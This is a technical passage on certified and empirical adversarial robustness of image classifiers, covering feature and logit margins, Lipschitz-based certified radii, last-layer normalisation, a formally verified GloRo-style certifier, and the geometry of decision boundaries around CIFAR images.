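Similar classes may also have similar weight vectors, even in balanced data. If two unit vectors have a cosine of 0.3 and all other pairs are perpendicular, the similar pair is 1.18 apart and the others 1.41, a ratio of 1.2. CIFAR-100 is a reasonable test of how much this matters, since it has many groups of related classes, such as five kinds of tree. Using the exact feature margin barely changed the ranking there, so similarity between classes evidently has little effect in robustly trained networks of this kind.

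That result needn't hold for a head that wasn't trained on the classes. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, maps images and phrases to vectors in the same space. To build a classifier, one takes the vector of a phrase such as "a photo of a cat" for each class, scales each vector to length 1, and uses them as the head. The logits are the cosines between the image vector and the phrase vectors, times a constant that cancels in the feature margin. The distances between the weight vectors depend on the wording of the class names, and no training on balanced classes has pushed the vectors towards a simplex.

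Two unit vectors are $\sqrt{2 - 2\cos}$ apart, which is 0.447 for a cosine of 0.9 and 1 for a cosine of 0.5. If a head contains both kinds of pair, two samples can be in one order by logit margin and the opposite order by feature margin when their logit margins differ by a factor of up to 2.24. Suppose one image has a logit margin of 0.05 over a class whose phrase has a cosine of 0.9 with the phrase for the image's own class, and another has a margin of 0.10 over a class with a cosine of 0.5. If no other class is close, the feature margins are 0.05/0.447 = 0.112 and 0.10/1 = 0.100, so the image with half the logit margin is further from its boundary.

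A component that all phrases share cancels in every weight difference, so high cosines aren't a problem in themselves, but they make the distances more sensitive to small differences in wording. Distances differ by a factor of 1.10 between cosines of 0.4 and 0.5, and by a factor of 1.41 between cosines of 0.8 and 0.9.

CLIP also scales the image's feature vector to length 1, so an attack can move it only along the surface of a sphere. If the head has no biases, every boundary passes through the centre of the sphere, and a feature vector at distance $d$ from a boundary is at an angle of $\arcsin d$ to it. The angle grows with the distance, so ranking the samples by either gives the same order.

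The samples that change rank are therefore mostly those whose closest competing class is unusually similar or dissimilar to the predicted one. An image of one spaniel breed whose only close competitor is another spaniel moves up when the logit margin is divided by the distance between the weight vectors, because a small logit gap between similar classes can correspond to a large distance to the boundary. An image moves down if an unrelated class has a logit close behind the leading one, because the logit margin then overstates the image's distance to the boundary relative to the rest of the test set.

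## How much of a feature margin carries over to the input

Correcting for unequal weight differences barely changed how well the margins ranked images in robustly trained networks. After this correction, the feature margin still differs from the input margin by the gain, the factor by which the feature map amplifies a small input change towards a class boundary. If a network's gain has a known upper limit, its feature margin guarantees a minimum input margin. For most networks no useful limit is known, so researchers can only measure how well the two margins agree.

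### From a Lipschitz constant to a certified radius

Suppose that the feature map $h$ has Lipschitz constant $L$ under the $\ell_2$ norm, and that a perturbation $\delta$ produces a tie between the predicted class $i$ and a rival $j$. Let $\eta = h(x+\delta) - h(x)$ be the resulting movement of the features. This movement must cancel the whole logit gap, so

$$f_i - f_j = -(w_i - w_j)\cdot\eta \;\le\; \|w_i - w_j\|_2\,\|\eta\|_2 \;\le\; \|w_i - w_j\|_2\, L\,\|\delta\|_2 .$$

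Dividing by the factors in front of $\|\delta\|_2$ and taking the nearest rival gives

$$\text{input margin} \;\ge\; \min_{j\neq i}\frac{f_i - f_j}{L\,\|w_i - w_j\|_2} \;=\; \frac{\text{feature margin}}{L}.$$

With $L = 2$ and a feature margin of 4, no perturbation shorter than 2 can change the class. This bound divides the feature margin by $L$, which caps the gain for every image and every direction, rather than by the gain at one image, as the linearised estimate does. It therefore needs no assumption about how the network behaves on the way to the boundary. Rescaling the features doesn't change the bound either, because multiplying them by 10 multiplies both $L$ and the feature margin by 10.

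Hein and Andriushchenko published an early certificate of this kind in 2017. As Brau and colleagues explain, its denominator is the largest gradient norm of the gap $f_i - f_j$. It already treats each pair of classes separately, but computing this maximum for a deep network is intractable.

Later work mostly uses a simpler formula, which divides the logit margin by $\sqrt{2}\,L_f$, where $L_f$ is the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, including the head. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) credits the formula to Tsuzuku and colleagues (2018) and Li and colleagues (2019). A perturbation $\delta$ can move the logit vector by at most $L_f\|\delta\|_2$, and the difference between two logits changes by at most $\sqrt 2$ times the distance the vector moves. For $\ell_\infty$ perturbations, with the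 logits also measured in $\ell_\infty$, the factor is 2 instead of $\sqrt 2$, because one logit can fall by the full amount while another rises by it.

This formula summarises the head by its spectral norm $\|W\|$, the largest factor by which the weight matrix can stretch a feature vector. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (Singla, Singla and Feizi, 2021) instead uses the pairwise bound derived above. The pairwise radius is always at least as large, because $\|w_i - w_j\|_2 \le \sqrt 2\,\|W\|$.

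Take a two-class head with weight vectors of length 1 and a cosine of 0.5 between them, and let $L = 1$. The vectors are $\sqrt{2 - 2\cdot 0.5} = 1$ apart, so a logit gap of 0.3 gives a pairwise radius of 0.30. The spectral norm of this head is $\sqrt{1.5}$, or about 1.22, and the other formula gives

$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt2 \cdot 1.22} \approx 0.17 .$$

The difference between the two radii grows with the number of classes. With 100 weight vectors that all have a cosine of 0.5 to each other, the spectral norm is about 7.1 and the second radius shrinks to 0.03, while the pairwise radius stays at 0.30. The norm is this large because the vectors share a common component, which doesn't affect any decision. Subtracting the average weight vector from each would lower the norm to 0.71 and raise the second radius to 0.30, equal to the pairwise one. The two formulas would still differ for heads whose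 weight differences vary in length, because the second uses one number for the whole head, and that number must be large enough for the longest difference.

### Last layer normalisation

Before the work of Singla and colleagues, networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 usually had an orthogonal head, whose weight vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. Its spectral norm is 1 and the difference between any two weight vectors has length $\sqrt2$, so the two formulas agree. But orthogonality makes training harder. If an update turns the cat vector towards the features of cats, the other vectors may have to turn as well to stay perpendicular to it. With 100 classes, each vector must stay perpendicular to 99 others, and Singla and colleagues argue that learning one class then undoes some of what the network has learned about the others.

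The pairwise bound is valid for any head, so they dropped the orthogonality requirement. But when they left the head unconstrained, the weight vectors often grew long and the certified radii were small. Their remedy, last layer normalisation, divides each weight vector by its length before computing the logits and leaves its direction free.

Singla and colleagues attribute the small radii to the long weight differences in the denominator. This can't be the full explanation, because doubling the final layer's parameters also doubles the logit gaps and so leaves the radii unchanged. A more likely cause is the effect of long weight differences on training. The cross-entropy loss pushes the features of two classes apart with a force of $p_j\,\|w_i - w_j\|_2$, where $p_j$ is the probability of the rival class. For a feature vector at distance 0.3 from the boundary and a weight difference of length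 1, the logit gap is 0.3 and the force is about 0.43. With a weight difference of length 20, the gap is 6 and the force is only about 0.05. Training can therefore lower the loss by lengthening the weight vectors, without moving the features away from the boundary. Normalisation prevents this.

On CIFAR-100, normalising the head improved both clean and certified accuracy at all eight network depths tested. The table shows three of these depths. Certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly with a certified $\ell_2$ radius of at least the stated size.

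| Convolutional layers | Head | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Orthogonal | 42.71% | 27.86% | 9.99% |
| 5 | Normalised | 45.86% | 31.93% | 13.21% |
| 15 | Orthogonal | 42.92% | 28.81% | 10.73% |
| 15 | Normalised | 47.72% | 33.52% | 13.76% |
| 40 | Orthogonal | 41.84% | 28.00% | 10.28% |
| 40 | Normalised | 42.94% | 29.71% | 11.99% |

Replacing the orthogonal head with the normalised one improved the 15-layer network the most, by 4.80 points in clean accuracy and 4.71 points in certified accuracy at 36/255. The share of correctly classified images with a large enough radius rose from 67% to 70%. Had it stayed at 67%, certified accuracy would still have risen by 3.2 points. The normalised head therefore helped mainly by letting the network classify more images correctly under the same limit on its gain.

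On CIFAR-10, where each weight vector has only nine constraints, normalisation made no significant difference. This result fits the explanation that the constraints on the head were the problem. It is also some of the better evidence that a head can reduce robustness, though only for networks whose feature map already has a fixed Lipschitz constant.

### When the bound is tight

A valid bound can still be nearly useless. A feature map that shrinks every change to a hundredth of its size satisfies $L = 1$, but its certified radii are tiny because its features barely move. For a large certified radius, the map's actual gain has to be close to the bound $L$.

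Designers therefore prefer layers that preserve lengths. Lai and colleagues build theirs from reflections, using the matrix

$$I - 2V(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top ,$$

which mirrors a vector and leaves its length unchanged for any $V$ with linearly independent columns. The activation function matters too. ReLU turns the pair (3, −2) into (3, 0) and loses the second number. MaxMin, a common replacement, sorts each pair and loses only the order. These choices also help training, because layers that shrink gradients leave the early layers with almost no signal to learn from.

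In the ideal case the bound is exact. Brau and colleagues consider two classes and a single score that is zero on the boundary. If the score is smooth and its gradient has length exactly 1 in a region around the boundary, the score equals the signed distance to the boundary there. Classifiers with this property are called signed distance classifiers. Real networks have creases, where the gradient changes abruptly, and a gradient of length 1 on either side of a crease doesn't guarantee an exact bound. For example, the score $|x| + 1$ has slope 1 or −1 everywhere except at $x = 0$, but the score is never zero. At $x = 3$ its certified radius is 4, although the input margin is infinite.

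Cross-entropy gives little incentive to enlarge the radius once the loss is small. Singla and colleagues therefore subtracted a multiple of the radius from the loss of each correctly classified image. Together with a new activation function, this raised the 15-layer network's certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a radius of 108/255 from 29.66% to 35.47% and lowered its clean accuracy by 0.29 points. Lai and colleagues object that the extra term can dominate the gradient. They argue that networks with a small Lipschitz constant have too little capacity to give every image a large margin, and propose a loss that aims for larger margins on most images.

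A certificate also depends on the claimed Lipschitz constant being correct. Singla and colleagues use convolutional layers that approximate an infinite series by its first terms. They estimate that the constant of their 40-layer network is no more than 1.0001, which would hardly affect any radius. But according to Lai and colleagues, Béthune and colleagues noted that this construction can produce layers with a constant above 1. If the true constant were 5% higher than assumed, every certified radius would be 5% too large.

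### GloRo networks and a verified certifier

In 2021, Leino and colleagues took a different approach with GloRo (globally robust) networks. They used ordinary layers, estimated during training how much each layer can stretch a vector, and trained the network to be robust according to that estimate. The network has an extra output class, which it predicts whenever an image fails the robustness check.

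Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, turned this design into a program with a machine-checked proof. It certifies a prediction at perturbation size $\varepsilon$ if, for every rival $j$,

$$f_i - f_j \;>\; \varepsilon\,\|w_i - w_j\|_2 \prod_{k} \|M_k\| ,$$

where the product runs over the spectral norms of all the weight matrices before the head. ReLU never increases a distance, so this product is a valid Lipschitz constant for the feature map. The condition is that the feature margin divided by $L$ exceeds $\varepsilon$, so the weight differences enter exactly as in the pairwise bound.

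Tobler and colleagues wanted a proof about the code as well as the formula because the published GloRo program had several flaws. One involved rescaling the features. They trained an ordinary MNIST network to 98.45% accuracy, then repeatedly halved the weights of the second-to-last layer and doubled those of the last. This changes no prediction and leaves the true bounds essentially the same, but the program computed far smaller ones. It reported that the network classified 98.42% of the test images both correctly and robustly at an $\ell_2$ size of 1.58. They then found adversarial examples within that distance for 8,682 of the 10,000 test images, and the program had certified all 8,682.

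The program also certified any output whose logits were all equal, at every perturbation size. An input with equal logits lies on every class boundary, so its margin is zero. A third flaw was that rounding made the computed Lipschitz constant zero when the weights were tiny.

Even without these bugs, the usual way to compute a spectral norm is unsafe for a certificate. The power method starts from a random vector $v$, multiplies it repeatedly by $M^\top M$, and reports $\|Mv\|/\|v\|$. This ratio never exceeds the true norm, so the estimate can be too small, which makes the certified radius too large. Tobler and colleagues instead use Gram iteration, which approaches the norm from above. It replaces $M$ with $M^\top M$ several times, takes the square root of the sum of the squared entries, and then undoes the repeated squaring. For a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 2, whose true norm is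 3, the estimate is 3.61 without any iterations, 3.14 after one and 3.01 after two.

On MNIST, the verified program certified 95.74% of the predictions of a network with eight hidden layers against perturbations of $\ell_2$ norm up to 0.3, 0.02 percentage points fewer than the GloRo program. Attacks failed to change 97.46% of the predictions, so at most 1.72% of the images were robust but not certified. Multiplying the norms of the layers usually greatly overestimates the network's Lipschitz constant, but the bound is tight here because the network was trained to satisfy it.

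The verified program handles only plain ReLU networks without convolutions or biases, which do badly on harder images. On CIFAR-10, the network had 57.7% clean accuracy and 35.95% certified accuracy at an $\ell_2$ perturbation size of 0.141. Computing tight bounds took hours. Tobler and colleagues cite 78.1% as the best certified accuracy at that size among networks whose certifying code has not been verified.

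### Certified and attack-measured accuracy

The size 0.141 is 36/255, so results at this limit can be compared over time. In 2021, Singla and colleagues trained a 15-layer network with the new activation function and the radius term in the loss. It had a certified accuracy of 62.96% on CIFAR-10, about 15 points below the best figure cited in 2025. The table compares recent CIFAR-10 results.

| Network | Perturbation limit | Certified accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
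|---|---|---|---|
| Verified certifier of Tobler and colleagues, 2025 | $\ell_2$, 0.141 | 35.95% | not reported |
| Best unverified result they cite, 2025 | $\ell_2$, 0.141 | 78.1% | not reported |
| Certifiably trained network of Melis and colleagues, 2026 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | 35.84% | 36.69% |
| Most robust model on RobustBench, 2026 | $\ell_\infty$, 8/255 | none | 75.28% |

An $\ell_\infty$ perturbation of 8/255 can have an $\ell_2$ size of 1.74, more than 12 times the limit at which the 78.1% holds, so that figure does not show that certified networks have overtaken adversarially trained ones.

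A certificate for one norm implies one for the other, but the implied radius can be much smaller. Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan (2026), in *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, define Lipschitz constants with one norm for the input and another for the output. If the input has 3,072 values, a perturbation of $\ell_\infty$ size $\varepsilon$ has an $\ell_2$ size of at most $\sqrt{3072}\,\varepsilon$, or about $55\varepsilon$. Changing the input norm from $\ell_2$ to $\ell_\infty$ can therefore multiply the constant by as much as 55. A certified $\ell_2$ radius of 36/255 guarantees an $\ell_\infty$ radius of only about 0.65/255, which is less than one step of a colour value.

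The two rows at 8/255 allow a fairer comparison. The number of images covered by the proof is less than half the number that survive the attacks on the RobustBench model. The networks also differ greatly in size, so the figures don't show how much certification itself reduces accuracy. The strongest results measured by attacks come without a guarantee for any individual image.

Transformers are also hard to certify. Their attention layers multiply the input by weights that depend on the input, so there is no finite limit on how strongly they amplify a change. Researchers have designed versions with a finite limit, but Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. The logit margin nonetheless ranked images well in the three robustly trained vision transformers tested by Ngnawé and colleagues, with a Kendall's $\tau$ between 0.71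 and 0.81. Explaining such agreement requires something other than a Lipschitz bound.

### Why a cap on the gain doesn't preserve order

Suppose that the gain lies between $\gamma_{\min}$ and $\gamma_{\max}$ for every image and every class boundary, and that the linear estimate is accurate. An image with feature margin $d$ then has an input margin between $d/\gamma_{\max}$ and $d/\gamma_{\min}$. By the same reasoning as for the weight differences, two images can be in opposite orders by feature margin and input margin only if their feature margins differ by a factor of less than

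$$\frac{\gamma_{\max}}{\gamma_{\min}} .$$

A Lipschitz constant bounds $\gamma_{\max}$ from above but allows $\gamma_{\min}$ to be as small as zero. The ratio $\gamma_{\max}/\gamma_{\min}$ can then be arbitrarily large, so the image with the larger margin in feature space may have the smaller margin in input space, whichever two images are compared.

The misordering that Ngnawé and colleagues warn of can occur even with a function of one variable. Let $x$ be a single pixel value on an unlimited scale, and let the logit gap between two classes be negative for $x < 0$ and zero at $x = 0$. The gap rises steadily to 0.9 at $x = 1$, falls to 0.5 at $x = 3$, and stays there. Its slope is never steeper than 0.9, so its Lipschitz constant is at most 1.

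| Image | Input margin | Logit gap and certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| $x = 1$ | 1 | 0.9 |
| $x = 3$ | 3 | 0.5 |

Both radii are valid, but they put the images in the wrong order because the first is 90% of the true margin and the second only 17%. A network can provide valid certificates without ranking images well, and vice versa.

### The isometry hypothesis

An isometry is a map that preserves distances. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that margin consistency arises when the feature map acts locally as an isometry apart from a change of scale, so that

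$$\|x - x'\| = \kappa\,\|h(x) - h(x')\|$$

with the same $\kappa$ throughout. The nearest boundary point in image space then corresponds to the nearest boundary point in feature space, and every input margin is $\kappa$ times the feature margin. In terms of the gain, $\gamma_{\min}$ equals $\gamma_{\max}$ and no two images can change places. If the weight differences are also equal, the logit margin gives the same ranking.

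An ordinary network cannot satisfy the hypothesis literally. If a feature map turns 3,072 numbers into 512, then to first order its output doesn't change along at least 2,560 independent input directions. Ngnawé and colleagues therefore require the property only in directions perpendicular to the boundary. This condition is much weaker than preserving all distances, and amounts to requiring about the same gain for all images.

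For each image, they measured the distance between its feature vector and that of the closest adversarial image FAB had found. Their evidence is that this distance correlated positively with both the input margin and the logit margin. They say only that local isometry may be the reason.

The first correlation bears directly on the hypothesis, since it relates a distance between images to a distance between features. The second tests something else. If the adversarial image lies on the boundary with class $j$, the features have moved by some $\eta$ that exactly cancels the gap, so

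$$f_i - f_j = \|w_i - w_j\|_2\,\|\eta\|_2\,\cos\alpha ,$$

where $\alpha$ is the angle between the movement and the shortest route to the boundary. For weight differences of similar length, the gap follows the feature distance as long as $\alpha$ varies little between images. An isometry would require $\alpha$ to be zero. The correlation would be just as strong if the features of every image moved at 60° to the shortest route and covered twice the necessary distance.

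Other results suggest that the features do move indirectly. Nern and colleagues tested a robust feature map on CIFAR-10, and for most of the images on which an attack failed, the features could move further than their distance to the boundary, but evidently not straight towards it. A nearly uniform gain towards the boundary therefore explains margin consistency more plausibly than a true isometry does.

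One could test the hypothesis directly by computing $\|J^\top u_{ij}\|$, the gain at each image towards its nearest boundary. This takes one backward pass per image and class pair, and the ratio of the largest to the smallest value would show how much reordering is possible. Ngnawé and colleagues do not report these values. The high $\tau$ of most robust networks does not independently confirm the hypothesis, because the hypothesis is meant to explain it.

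### Two networks with uneven margins

Two of the 32 networks in their main tests break the pattern. Ngnawé and colleagues call them DI0 and XU80, and they are the networks of Ding and of Xu with a $\tau$ of 0.28 and 0.43. (One table in the paper credits DI0 to Wu and colleagues, but the text and a second table correctly name Ding and colleagues.)

A network with low margin consistency can still be robust. XU80 has a robust accuracy of 63.89%, the third highest of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks. Unlike the others, the two networks with low consistency were trained with methods that enlarge input margins directly. Standard adversarial training uses the same perturbation limit for every image, whereas a method that works on each image's own margin might lower the gain most where the margin is smallest. Suppose that two images have feature margins of 1 and 2 and that the gain is 10 for both, so their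 input margins are 0.1 and 0.2. If training lowers the gain to 4 for the first image only, its input margin becomes 0.25, and the order reverses while the feature margins stay the same. This would explain the low correlations, but nobody has checked whether the gain in these networks is this uneven.

Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network to predict input margins from the feature vectors, and they call its output a pseudo-margin. The pseudo-margin raises $\tau$ and makes vulnerable images much easier to detect at a limit of 8/255.

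| Network | Score | $\tau$ | AUROC | False positives at 95% detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI0 | Logit margin | 0.28 | 0.675 | 82.56% |
| DI0 | Pseudo-margin | 0.57 | 0.885 | 51.13% |
| XU80 | Logit margin | 0.43 | 0.833 | 83.42% |
| XU80 | Pseudo-margin | 0.62 | 0.937 | 33.00% |

The improvement is consistent with the gain varying between images in a way that can be predicted from the features. A nonlinear function of $z$ can learn that a given distance to the boundary is safer in one part of feature space than in another, which a linear head can't do. Both values of $\tau$ are still below those of the other 30 networks, which were at least 0.68 without any correction. Training the pseudo-margin also requires thousands of attacks, and it learns to reproduce FAB's estimates, including any errors.

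Those estimates may be less reliable for XU80, because Xu and colleagues used FAB during training to find the nearest boundary points. A network trained against one attack may be harder for that attack than for others, so FAB may overestimate some of XU80's margins. That would lower $\tau$ even if the true margins agreed well. Repeating the comparison with a different minimum-distance attack would show whether this happened.

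### The boundary around an image

The input margin measures the distance to only the nearest point on the decision boundary. Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, examined the boundary in many directions. For 100 correctly classified CIFAR-10 images, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changes the class, then for the shortest one at right angles to the first, and so on for up to 50 directions. They also sampled 100 random directions within the space that these perturbations span.

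The boundary stayed close as Paiton and colleagues added directions. Its distance grew slowly and smoothly, and was seldom much greater between two chosen directions than along them. For the normally trained network, the perturbations became visible only after the fiftieth direction. These results are evidence against the idea that adversarial examples are isolated points or lie on narrow spikes of a wrong class. But the sampled distances are probably somewhat too short, because the researchers left out every direction in which the boundary lay beyond the valid range of pixel values. In some cases this left only about 40% of the directions for the normally trained network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

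The search could continue for 50 directions, although with ten classes an image has only nine logit gaps. If the gaps were linear in the pixel values, a change orthogonal to all nine of their gradients would leave every gap unchanged, and an exact search would find no more boundaries after nine directions. The gradients must therefore change direction as the image changes. As a result, the gain at the original image is a poor guide to the distance to the boundary along most of the 50 directions, even if it predicts the distance to the nearest boundary well.

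Adversarial training moved the boundary further away and made it flatter, especially near the images. (The abstract seems to say that adversarial training reduces boundary distances, but the results show an increase.) Training method affected both distance and curvature much more than architecture or accuracy on clean images did. A flatter boundary brings the linear estimate closer to the true distance, which may partly explain why margins at the head rank images well in adversarially trained networks.

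But flatness alone doesn't make the gain equal across images, and Paiton and colleagues did not compare their distances with logit or feature margins. They found that more classes tend to lie close to an image after adversarial training. The mix of nearby classes became more even for eight of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, all except birds and ships. When more classes are at similar distances, small variations in the gain or the weight differences are more likely to determine which boundary is nearest, and a margin measured only against the runner-up class is more likely to miss the nearest boundary.
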